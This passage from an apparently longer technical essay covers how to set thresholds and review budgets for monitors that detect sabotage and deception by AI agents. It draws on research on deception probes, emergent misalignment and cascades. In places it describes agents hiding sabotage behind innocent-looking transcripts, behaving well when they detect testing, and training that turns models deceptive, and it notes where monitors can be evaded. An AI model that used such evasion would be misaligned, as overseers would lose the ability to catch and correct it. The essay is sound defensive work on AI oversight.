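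The same approach can work within a single transcript. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that E-valuator, the step-by-step method described earlier, uses the ratio between how probable the scores so far are for failed runs and for successful runs. The developer has to estimate that ratio from labelled examples, which weakens the guarantee and requires some failed runs. The test on weekly or daily counts needs a trustworthy false alarm rate and a guess at the size of the increase, but no positives.

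Real traffic can break the assumptions behind all these tests. If a few large customers raised the standard deviation of the daily count from 32 to 100, a clean version would have 1,070 or more flags on about one day in four, and each such day would multiply wealth by at least 11. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a failure of this kind on real forecasting data, where sequential change detectors raised alarms in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. It recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee. In that study, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. The company would therefore do better to investigate the new version after an alarm than to withdraw it automatically.

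## Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company's monitor flags about 140 harmless transcripts for every real positive. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads someone to read the transcript, but not if it halts a customer's work. To choose between thresholds, the company has to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a miss.

### The expected-cost rule

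Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the basic principle: for each case, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that acting on a harmless transcript costs a, and that leaving a positive alone costs m more than acting on it would. If the transcript has a probability p of being positive, acting wastes (1 − p)·a on average and doing nothing loses p·m. Acting is therefore cheaper when

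p / (1 − p) > a / m

The left-hand side is the odds that the transcript is positive, given its score. These equal the prior odds, π / (1 − π), times the likelihood ratio of the score, so the company should act when

likelihood ratio > (a / m) × (1 − π) / π

If reading a transcript costs $10 and missing a positive costs $10 million, the cost ratio is one millionth. With ten positives per million transcripts, (1 − π) / π is 99,999, and multiplying the two gives a likelihood-ratio cut-off of about 0.1. A transcript is therefore worth reading even if its score is nine times as probable for a benign case as for a positive.

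At these prices, reading every transcript would cost $10 million a day and prevent $100 million in losses. Skipping the least suspicious transcripts would lower the total cost. In the earlier bell-curve example, where positives average 4 and hard negatives make up 5% of benign traffic, the rule's threshold is a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which corresponds to a score of 1.44. The company would read about 107,000 transcripts a day and catch 99.5% of the positives, for a total daily cost of $1.6 million, including losses from the positives it missed.

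The staff can read only 1,000 transcripts, so the budget sets the threshold instead of the cost rule. The budget runs out at a score of 4.06, where a transcript has a 0.16% chance of being a real positive. Reading that transcript costs $10 and would save $16,000 on average, so by this calculation the company should hire more readers.

The calculation assumes that readers recognise every positive and that reading one prevents the whole loss. If readers recognise only a fifth of positives, or read them after most of the damage is done, the company should multiply m by the share of the loss that reading prevents. If that share is one-fifth, the cut-off rises to 0.5. If it is less than a tenth, reading everything is no longer worthwhile.

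The $10 million is invented, but research on containing possibly misaligned models generally treats a miss as far costlier than a needless review.

### A threshold for each response

Halting an agent's session is more disruptive than reading its transcript. If a needless halt costs $5,000, the cost ratio is one in 2,000 and the cut-off is about 50, or 500 times the cut-off for reading. The table applies the rule to three responses in the bell-curve example, with an invented cost of $500,000 for wrongly suspending a customer's account.

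| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Score threshold | False alarms a day | Positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | $10 | 0.1 | 1.44 | 107,000 | 99.5% |
| Halt the session | $5,000 | 50 | 3.52 | 3,400 | 69% |
| Suspend the account | $500,000 | 5,000 | 5.76 | 4 | 4% |

No single threshold would suit all three. If a company suspended accounts at the threshold for reading, it would suspend most of its customers, and if it read only at the threshold for suspension, it would miss 96% of the positives. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes the same arrangement in medicine and other fields, where graded actions may need two or three thresholds on one probability scale.

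The threshold for halting is lower than the 4.06 that the review budget allows, so the company would halt sessions that nobody had time to read. This follows from the assumptions, because one halt in 500 prevents a $10 million loss, which makes a halt worth $20,000 on average. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must think that a miss costs less, that positives are rarer, or that the monitor separates them from negatives less well. The calculation compares halting only with doing nothing. If someone could read the transcript within minutes while the agent waited, fewer immediate halts would be worthwhile.

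The cost of a miss also varies between transcripts. An agent that can only draft text may do $10,000 of damage, while one that controls a payment system could do $1 billion. If the base rate were the same for both, the cut-off for reading a transcript would be 100 for the first agent and 0.001 for the second. The company can therefore set a lower threshold for agents with more dangerous permissions, since it knows what each agent is permitted to do even if it has never seen a positive.

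The company needs likelihood ratios because its monitor's scores aren't calibrated probabilities. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best threshold on a calibrated score is the cost of acting divided by the loss from a miss, which would be one in a million for reading and 0.05% for halting. Calibrating a score at one in a million takes real positives, and the company has none.

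### Google DeepMind's error weights

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms among hard negatives. The hard negatives were security requests, such as a question about how a past data breach happened.

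These weights make one missed attack count as much as 10,000 false alarms, even though the weight on the false alarm rate is ten times the weight on the miss rate. Attacks are so rare that a percentage point of false alarms involves far more prompts than a percentage point of misses. At the company's base rate of one attack in 100,000 prompts, a million prompts include ten attacks. An extra percentage point of false alarms is then 10,000 harmless prompts with a combined weight of 50, or 0.005 each. An extra percentage point of misses is a tenth of an attack with a weight of 5, or 50 per attack.

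In general, if a developer puts weights of v on the false alarm rate and w on the miss rate, the best threshold is at a likelihood ratio of v / w. This is 10 for Google DeepMind's weights, whatever the base rate. The implied value of a miss, measured in false alarms, is

(w / v) × (1 − π) / π

With the same weights, one miss would count as much as about 100 false alarms if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, and about 100,000 if one in a million were. The researchers justify the weights partly by the rarity of "true negatives", by which they seem to mean attacks. They also wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but accepted occasional false alarms on hard negatives.

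The weights may not favour hard negatives in this way when counted per prompt. If hard negatives made up 5% of harmless traffic, flagging one would count about three-quarters as much as flagging an ordinary prompt. If they made up 1%, flagging one would count four times as much, because each would be a larger share of its group. The weight of 2 affected the overall test scores but did not directly affect the thresholds, because the validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, according to the paper's list of datasets.

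The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. They published both sets of results, which the table compares for the rolling-window attention probe described earlier.

| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
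| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |
| False alarms worth one miss at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Raising the weight roughly halved the share of short attacks missed and more than tripled false alarms on ordinary prompts. The change suggests that the researchers adjusted the weights until the error rates looked acceptable, rather than deciding beforehand how much a miss should count. That is a reasonable way to find out which error rates one will accept, but it required labelled attacks, which Google DeepMind's security experts could write. The company's engineers have no comparable set of concealed sabotage to test a weight on.

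### Accuracy and F-scores

Some criteria imply a weighting of misses against false alarms without stating it. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, treats the two as equally bad. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. To maximise accuracy, the company would flag a transcript only when it was more likely than not to be positive. That requires a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, and in the bell-curve example the monitor would catch one positive in 1,800.

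An F-score combines precision and the detection rate. With TP for positives caught, FN for positives missed and FP for false alarms, it is

F = (1 + β²)·TP / [(1 + β²)·TP + β²·FN + FP]

The developer chooses β. The best-known version sets it to 1, while a β of 0.5 favours precision. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 for a monitor that checks a model's checkpoints, the copies saved during further training, for emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

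The monitor measures how far a checkpoint's activations have moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. It uses this to predict the share of the model's answers that are misaligned, and raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds a set level. Nghiem and colleagues compared 13 alarm levels from 1% to 20% on 624 checkpoints. The F-score was highest at 5% (93.6%), but they chose 6% (93.4%) because the monitor missed 8.4% of dangerous checkpoints at that level, compared with 16.0% at 5%. The false alarm rate was 2.2% at 6% and 1.4% at 5%.

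The two miss rates cover different sets of checkpoints, because the level also determined which ones counted as dangerous. There were 188 at 5% and 167 at 6%, so part of the improvement may come from no longer counting borderline checkpoints as dangerous.

The relative weight an F-score gives to false alarms and misses depends on how well the monitor performs. Flagging one more case raises the score only if the case's probability of being positive is greater than F / (1 + β²). At an F-score of 93.4% with β = 0.5, that threshold is about 75%, so the F-score weights a false alarm about three times as heavily as a miss. That is a strange weighting for a monitor whose alarm only prompts a fuller test of the checkpoint, and Nghiem and colleagues were right to give misses more weight than the F-score did.

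In the company's bell-curve example, the highest F-score with β = 0.5 is only about 7%, and the corresponding probability is 5.6%. The same formula now weights a miss 17 times as heavily as a false alarm. The monitor would flag three harmless transcripts a day and catch 3% of the positives. An F-score also depends on the base rate in the test data. More than a quarter of Nghiem and colleagues' checkpoints were dangerous, so a level chosen on them would be a poor guide for a company with ten positives in a million.

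### Net benefit, minimax and minimax regret

Medical researchers often compare tests by net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from cases caught at a stated exchange rate:

net benefit = π·d − (1 − π)·f·(a / m)

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of exchange rates, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. For halting sessions, the exchange rate counts 2,000 false alarms as equal to one caught positive. At a threshold of 3.52, the monitor catches 6.9 positives a day and halts 3,400 harmless sessions, which count as 1.7 positives, so the net benefit is about 5.1 positives a day. The net benefit is zero if no sessions are halted and −490 if all of them are.

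Net benefit is the expected-cost rule in different units, and it needs the same base rate. If a developer computed it on a test set in which half the transcripts were positive, halting everything would appear to have a high net benefit. The developer could instead compute net benefit at several base rates, but would then need a way to choose among thresholds that each do best at a different rate.

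Minimax chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case cost. If the base rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the worst case is either all benign or all positive, and the best threshold makes the two equally costly:

a·f = m·(1 − d)

A monitor that halts sessions would have to stop more than a third of the harmless ones to guard against the case where every transcript is sabotage. Google DeepMind's project used a criterion of the same form in an early automated search for probe designs, which minimised the largest of several weighted error rates instead of their average.

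Minimax is more sensible if the company can put bounds on the base rate. Suppose it is sure that the rate is between 1 and 100 positives per million. For halting, the worst case is 100 per million, so minimax gives the same threshold as the expected-cost rule at that rate. Minimax regret is less pessimistic. Regret is the difference between the cost of the chosen threshold and the cost of the best threshold for the true base rate. The company picks the threshold whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies these criteria to the bell-curve example.

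| Criterion | Score threshold | Harmless sessions halted a day | Positives caught | Daily cost at 1 per million | Daily cost at 100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at 1 per million | 4.62 | 220 | 27% | $8 million | $732 million |
| Expected cost at 10 per million | 3.52 | 3,400 | 69% | $20 million | $331 million |
| Minimax regret | 3.02 | 8,800 | 84% | $46 million | $209 million |
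| Minimax | 2.60 | 18,300 | 92% | $92 million | $171 million |

Minimax regret keeps the regret to about $37 million a day at either extreme. It gives the same threshold as the expected-cost rule would at 32 positives per million, although nobody has claimed that this is the true rate. It is a reasonable compromise for a company that trusts its upper and lower limits on the rate but not any figure between them. The threshold still depends on those limits, and would fall again if the upper one were raised to 1,000 per million. Both minimax criteria also need the costs and the detection rate at each threshold, so they remove only the need for a single estimate of the rate of positives.

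### What a false alarm costs

The $10 for reading a transcript pays for the reader's time, but false alarms cause other problems. A needless halt interrupts someone's work, and an accusation can do harm even if the company withdraws it. Swets and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening, where doctors who use a lower threshold find more cancers but also tell more healthy women that they may have the disease, which causes distress and leads to further costly examinations.

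False halts also fall unevenly across harmless sessions. In the bell-curve example, the halting threshold of 3.52 stops 0.02% of ordinary sessions but 6.5% of hard negatives. Hard negatives are 5% of harmless traffic but account for 94% of the false halts. A security firm that runs 100 such sessions a day would have six or seven of them halted. An average cost of $5,000 per halt would badly understate the damage if that customer left.

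Lost trust can also reduce detection. If customers who send a fifth of the traffic moved to an agent without a monitor, a fifth of the positives might go unmonitored. Engineers may switch off a monitor that keeps blocking their work, and Axelsson expected security staff to ignore alarms that were nearly always false.

Reader inattention makes the harm from false alarms grow faster than their number, which the expected-cost rule doesn't allow for. Suppose readers recognise 90% of the positives in a queue of 1,000 transcripts. In the bell-curve example, the monitor puts 48% of positives in that queue, so the company finds 43% of them. Lowering the threshold to double the queue to 2,000 would include 59% of positives, but if tired readers then recognised only 70% of those, the company would find just 41%. A developer can test for this by adding known positives to the queue and measuring how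 many the readers recognise at different queue lengths.

### Using a detector to train a model

A miss can do more harm when the detector's output helps to train the model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). During training, people or models compare pairs of answers, and the model being trained learns to produce the kind they prefer. In SOLiD, an expensive expert judges the answers that a probe flags as suspicious, while a cheaper labeller, who tends to prefer convincing lies, judges the rest. Training may therefore reward a lie that the probe misses.

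Half the answers in Cundy and Gleave's data were deceptive, so the factor (1 − π) / π was 1 and rarity didn't raise the cut-off. They call false alarms a "costly nuisance" because each one sends an honest answer to the expert, and note that developers have an economic incentive to avoid them by accepting a lower detection rate.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a model trained with a common method that gives feedback on the model's own answers became deceptive in over 85% of its answers when the probe's detection rate was below about 75%. At high detection rates it became mostly honest. Another type of training, which used only answers written in advance, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. They recommend a detection rate above 90%, along with other precautions.

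The sharp change means that the harm from a miss is not fixed. If a monitor is used only on a finished model, lowering its detection rate from 90% to 70% triples the number of misses. During training, the same reduction could turn a mostly honest model into a mostly deceptive one. The expected-cost rule would not predict this shift because it treats each case separately, so a developer has to measure how the trained model behaves at each threshold.

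Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models and again found less undetected deception at high detection rates. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend is encouraging, but even the best result was about one answer in seven.

Probes achieved high detection rates with few false alarms only when their training data matched the data they were labelling. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues report that, at a 90% detection rate, matched probes flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. If experts have to check half of all honest answers, the method loses most of its cost advantage.

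A cheaper version of SOLiD rejects every flagged answer without consulting an expert, so a false alarm penalises an honest answer instead of costing money. This version performed about as well as the original when false alarms were rare, and the paper reports no loss of performance even in a test where the false alarm rate reached roughly 50%. However, the researchers' summary describes the two versions as equivalent only when false alarms are rare. That narrower claim is safer to rely on because the test used a single dataset.

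All these detection rates come from lies written in advance, and Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues note that a model's activations may differ when it chooses to lie. A developer who detects 90% of the prewritten lies could therefore detect a smaller share of the lies a model tells during training.

### The objection that the costs are guesses

Nobody has measured what a case of concealed sabotage costs. The $10 million could be an average of 99 misses that cost $10,000 each and one that costs $1 billion, and nobody would learn that average from seeing a few of the $10,000 misses. A critic could say that using such a figure in a formula only makes a guess look precise.

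The usual reply is that any threshold implies how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, even if no one writes it down. Swets and colleagues mention a 5% probability of cancer as a possible threshold for further tests. A doctor who uses it counts one missed cancer as heavily as 19 needless follow-ups, or 49 if the threshold is 2%.

The company's own threshold also implies a value for a miss. A score of 4.06 has a likelihood ratio of about 160 in the bell-curve example. If the company chooses to read transcripts only down to that score, it values a miss at 625 times the cost of a review, or $6,250. If it halts sessions at the same score, it values a miss at $3.1 million. Both figures can't be right, so a company that uses one threshold for both responses has set it wrong for at least one of them, whatever a miss really costs.

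This reply shows that the company can't avoid setting a price, but not what the price should be. The implied price is also uncertain, because it depends on the base rate. At one positive per million, the $6,250 becomes $62,500, and at 100 per million it becomes $625. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who study how values should affect the standards of evidence in science, similarly conclude that choosing a threshold requires information about the base rate as well as the consequences of error.

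A range of costs is easier to defend than a single figure. Flores and colleagues cite an earlier observation that experts can rarely give an exact cost ratio but can often give plausible limits, and they recommend averaging a classifier's performance over the range between those limits. For the company, uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about the base rate multiply. If a miss costs between $1 million and $100 million, and there are between 1 and 100 positives per million, the cut-off could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5,000 for halting a session and from 0.001 to 10 for reading a transcript. Even 10 is well below the 160 at which the review budget runs out, so in this example the case for reading more transcripts doesn't depend on knowing the exact cost of a miss, but the decision to halt a session does.

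## Spending a limited review budget

The cost rule favours reading far more than 1,000 transcripts a day, but the review budget sets the threshold until the company hires more readers. With a million transcripts and 1,000 reviews, the staff read the 0.1% with the highest scores. They don't need the base rate, the cost of a miss or a well-calibrated probe to do this. Passing every score through the logistic function changes the numbers but not their order, so the staff would still read the same 1,000 transcripts.

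In the bell-curve example, the budget runs out at a score of 4.06, and the queue contains 48% of the positives.

Naagarajan and Streif report that when their detector of silent agent failures flags 10% of successful runs, its precision is 25% if one run in 20 fails and 6% if one in 100 does. They therefore recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed number

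The company could keep the threshold at 4.06 or read the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts each day. Both policies select the same transcripts until the traffic or the scores change. The table assumes that when a fixed threshold flags more than 1,000 transcripts in a day, the staff read a random 1,000 of them.

| Change | Flags a day, fixed threshold | Positives read, fixed threshold | Cut-off, fixed number | Positives read, fixed number |
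|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 48% | 4.06 | 48% |
| Traffic doubles | 2,000 | 24% | 4.33 | 37% |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 3,100 | 15% | 4.56 | 29% |
| Benign scores fall by 0.5 | 260 | 48% | 3.56 | 67% |

Reading a fixed number of transcripts is better after every change, because staff always read the most suspicious ones. Calibration errors can be as large as these shifts. In the AgentDojo experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged nearly 20%, and an error of that size would nearly double the company's queue.

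The drawback, as with automatic recalibration, is that the size of the queue no longer shows when scores have shifted. If benign scores rose by 0.5, the share of positives among the transcripts read would fall from 48% to 29% without anyone noticing. The company can detect such a shift by counting the transcripts that exceed the old threshold of 4.06 while still reading the top 1,000.

Ranking also requires waiting for the day's transcripts. A monitor that blocks an action can't wait, so it needs a threshold, which the company could base on the previous day's cut-off.

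Either policy can spend most of the budget on one kind of work. In the bell-curve example, hard negatives make up 97% of the queue. In the AgentDojo experiment, a monitor that used only visible information flagged 14% of harmless cases in the Slack tasks but under 3% overall. These percentages are rough because they are based on only two false alarms. If one customer's security tests filled the queue every day, the company could cap that customer's share, but might then miss positives among those cases.

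### How a cascade works

A cascade stretches the budget by having a costlier monitor, usually a language model, read some transcripts before people do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a version with two cut-offs on the probe's score:

1. If the score is at or below the lower cut-off, the system passes the case.
2. If the score is at or above the upper cut-off, the system flags it.
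3. If the score is in between, the language model reads the case and decides.

Suppose the company sets the cut-offs at 2.95 and 5, and the language model flags 80% of the positives and 9% of the harmless transcripts it reads.

| Probe score | Harmless transcripts a day | Positives a day | Harmless sent to readers | Positives sent to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.95 or lower | 990,000 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
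| Between 2.95 and 5 | 10,000 | 6.9 | 900 | 5.6 |
| 5 or higher | 68 | 1.6 | 68 | 1.6 |

The readers still have fewer than 1,000 transcripts, but their queue now contains 71% of the positives instead of 48%.

Cunningham and colleagues give the cost per case of such a system as

cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage

where f is the share of harmless cases that reach the second stage. They leave harmful cases out because these are a negligible part of real traffic. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that go off course, also finds that harmless work determines this share. Its first stage checks each step against fixed text patterns and sends 25.8% of steps to a language model, at $0.0003 each. At that price, a transcript of 60 steps would cost the company 1.8 cents. Checking all million transcripts would cost $18,000 a day, and checking 10,000 would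 cost $180.

### Results from real cascades

Google DeepMind combined its rolling-window attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%, using the error weights described earlier. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. If those cases had been chosen at random, the error would have been about 2.59%, so the improvement must come from choosing cases on which the probe was unreliable. The error rose again when more cases went to Flash than in the best cascade.

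The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers compared cut-offs by their results on the test data, which tends to overstate how well the best one performs. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the cascade used Flash, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Its claim that the cascade cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash fits the smaller figure better.

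To choose the cut-offs, the researchers started by sending every case to the language model. They then returned cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that added less error per language-model call saved. This method requires labelled attacks. Without them, the company would have to set its lower cut-off by what it can spend on the language model and its upper one by how many harmless transcripts score that high.

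McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested cascades on a different task, spotting conversations that could lead to significant harm. They sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. A cascade that sent 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well as that model reading every case. Cascades generally matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute, but none beat the best language model's peak performance.

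Choosing cases near the median worked because half the test cases were positive, so the median was close to the boundary between the two groups. With ten positives in a million, the median transcript is harmless. In the bell-curve example, if the company sent the language model the 10% of transcripts closest to the median, they would include about one in 21,000 of the positives.

### Errors that both stages share

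A second stage helps only if it can correct the first stage's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even though a weaker classifier screened the cases first. They attribute this to the two stages making uncorrelated errors, so that the first removed many harmless prompts the second would have flagged.

The company's probe mostly raises false alarms on hard negatives, such as fiction about liars, and a language model may flag the same texts. If the model flagged 30% of the harmless transcripts it read instead of 9%, the readers would receive about 3,000 transcripts a day. The company would then have to raise the lower cut-off to 3.56, and the readers' queue would contain 57% of the positives instead of 71%. If the model flagged 80% of everything it read, the queue would contain 44% of the positives, which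 is worse than using the probe alone.

The language model can't correct the probe's misses, because it never receives positives that the probe scores low, even those it would easily have caught. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by finding prompts that the weaker classifier scores as safe.

If an agent hides sabotage behind an innocent-looking transcript, the probe may flag it, but a language model that reads only text may then clear it, even though the company monitors activations to catch such cases. The upper cut-off sends the highest scores straight to people, so they still review some of these cases. The company can also have staff read a sample of the transcripts on which the two monitors disagree most.

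### Why some reviews should go to unflagged transcripts

If staff read only flagged transcripts, every positive they confirm is one the monitor caught, so the measured detection rate is 100% no matter how many positives the monitor missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan:

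| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsies that found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But doctors took biopsies from three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling up each group to account for patients without biopsies gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan's detection rate is 57%.

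The correction is unstable when reviewers find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%, and with one case it would be 87%.

Random review is less informative when positives are as rare as the company's. Suppose the staff spend 200 of their 1,000 daily reviews on random unflagged transcripts and find no positives in 30 days. With 6,000 reviews, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed positives is about 3 / 6,000, or 500 per million. The assumed rate of all positives, caught or missed, is ten per million, so the staff would learn almost nothing about the monitor's misses from a month of reviews. Lowering the bound to ten per million would take 300,000 reviews, or about four years.

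Measuring the detection rate itself takes even longer. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random cases needed is approximately

d(1 − d) / (w²·π)

where d is the detection rate, w the standard error one will accept and π the base rate. For a detection rate of 50% with a standard error of ten percentage points, the company would need 2.5 million reviews.

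Random review is still useful for finding common failures that the probe doesn't respond to. If an update made the agent conceal failures in 0.5% of its transcripts, 200 random reviews a day would include one such case on average. Reducing the flagged queue from 1,000 to 800 to make room for these reviews only modestly lowers the share of all positives that fall in the queue, from 48% to 44%.

### Sampling by score

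The staff can get more from those 200 reviews by sampling high-scoring transcripts more often and correcting for it afterwards. Each confirmed positive counts as 1/p cases, where p was the chance that its transcript would be chosen for review. The number of positives is then estimated as

total = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ

for k confirmed cases. In the bell-curve example, the company might divide its reviews like this:

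| Probe score | Transcripts a day | Positives among them | Reviews a day | Weight of each confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.15 | 800 | 4.4 | 800 | 1 |
| 3 to 4.15 | 8,400 | 4.0 | 150 | 56 |
| 2 to 3 | 37,400 | 1.4 | 40 | 935 |
| Below 2 | 953,400 | 0.2 | 10 | 95,340 |

In 30 days, the staff would find about two positives among the unflagged transcripts. With purely random review, they would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one.

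Suppose they also confirm 132 positives in the flagged queue. The two missed cases count as 112, so the estimated total is 244 and the estimated detection rate is 54%. The true rate is 44%. The estimate is too high because the month's sample happened to include none of the positives that scored below 3. If the sample had contained one missed case instead of two, the estimated rate would have been 70%, and with none it would have been 100%. The estimated total is right on average, but a single month's result can be far off.

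Marchant and Rubinstein go further and update the sampling probabilities as labels come in. They draw a small batch, have people label it, use the labels to re-estimate where positives are likely, and then draw the next batch. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on six of their seven tests.

All these methods need every transcript to have some chance of review. They also work well only if missed positives tend to score higher than harmless transcripts. If a kind of sabotage has no effect on the probe's score, nearly all its cases will be in the lowest band, which gets only ten reviews a day. The company should therefore keep some reviews purely random, and could sample others by a separate signal, such as whether the agent had access to a payment system.

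### How many positives do readers miss?

The calculations so far assume that readers recognise every positive, but people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a visual target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when 1% of trials did.

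Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. People miss very rare types of target even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

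About 0.5% of the transcripts in the company's queue are positives. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, gives roughly the same rate for cancer in mammography. Transcript reviewers' miss rates may differ from radiologists' because reading a transcript is not a visual search.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that misses were easy to reduce, which suggests that many are slips people could correct. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses to lapses of attention. The company could keep readers' shifts short and let them reopen a transcript they have just cleared, but it would still need to measure how much they miss.

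Airports measure how often screeners detect weapons by projecting fictitious ones into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system tells screeners immediately when a threat they detected was artificial, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. The company could do the same by adding 20 known positives a day to the queue. If the readers recognised 420 of the 600 added in a month, their detection rate would be 70%, give or take four percentage points. If they also confirmed 92 real positives that month, the queue probably contained about 131 real positives.

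Seeded cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter that was present in 10% of 250 trials. When they added 50 trials with known targets and told people afterwards where each target was, people found more of the targets in the original trials, with no increase in false alarms. Further tests suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback itself. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier study that used bursts of frequent targets and found more false alarms.

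In Becker and colleagues' experiments, seeding helped mainly with targets that resembled the seeded ones. If the company seeded only false reports of success, its readers might get better at spotting those but not sabotage. The company should seed several kinds of positive and report the readers' detection rate for each. It also has to remove the seeded cases from its incident counts and calibration data.

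### Confirming an alarm when the text looks innocent

A reader who opens a flagged transcript may find nothing wrong with it. The probe's score can't settle the matter, because even a transcript scoring 6 has only a 7.5% chance of being real in the bell-curve example. The reader needs evidence that doesn't come from the probe:

1. Find the steps where the score is highest, and read those first.
2. Compare what the agent said there with tool outputs, file changes and access logs.
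3. Rerun the agent from just before those steps many times, and look for openly harmful behaviour.
4. Change one thing in the reruns, such as whether the agent appears to be monitored, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Reruns use computing power instead of readers' time. If the agent would commit recognisable sabotage in 10% of reruns, 30 reruns have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. But an agent that detects it is being tested may behave well in all 30, so clean reruns don't rule out sabotage.

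Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to do anything drastic, such as withdrawing the model. According to the essay, if an internal detector flagged an action as having very bad consequences, but nobody could understand how they would come about even after an explanation, decision-makers would probably not act on it, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. On this view, a probe is most useful for finding inputs on which the model does something people can recognise as harmful. It can also support one interpretation of a harmful act over another, such as deliberate sabotage over an accident.

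The essay also warns that a developer who searches hard enough for such inputs might be able to make any model look misaligned. The company can guard against this by running the same search on transcripts with low probe scores. If 30 reruns produce sabotage just as often on those transcripts, the behaviour is not evidence that the original alarm was right.

This is a prediction about what will persuade people, and it doesn't show whether probes are accurate. Redwood Research also accepts that internal evidence might be enough if it clearly predicted the model's behaviour. Less drastic responses need less proof, so the company could reduce an agent's permissions or read more of its transcripts after an unexplained alarm, even if it couldn't justify withdrawing the model.

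Readers therefore need a third label, "unresolved", besides "confirmed" and "harmless". If they mark every unexplained alarm as harmless, any well-hidden deception among them will enter the benign calibration set and count against the monitor's precision. Unresolved transcripts can be reviewed again when a better method or a similar case appears. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend keeping alerts in the audit trail, because someone could otherwise use a monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

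### After a confirmed case

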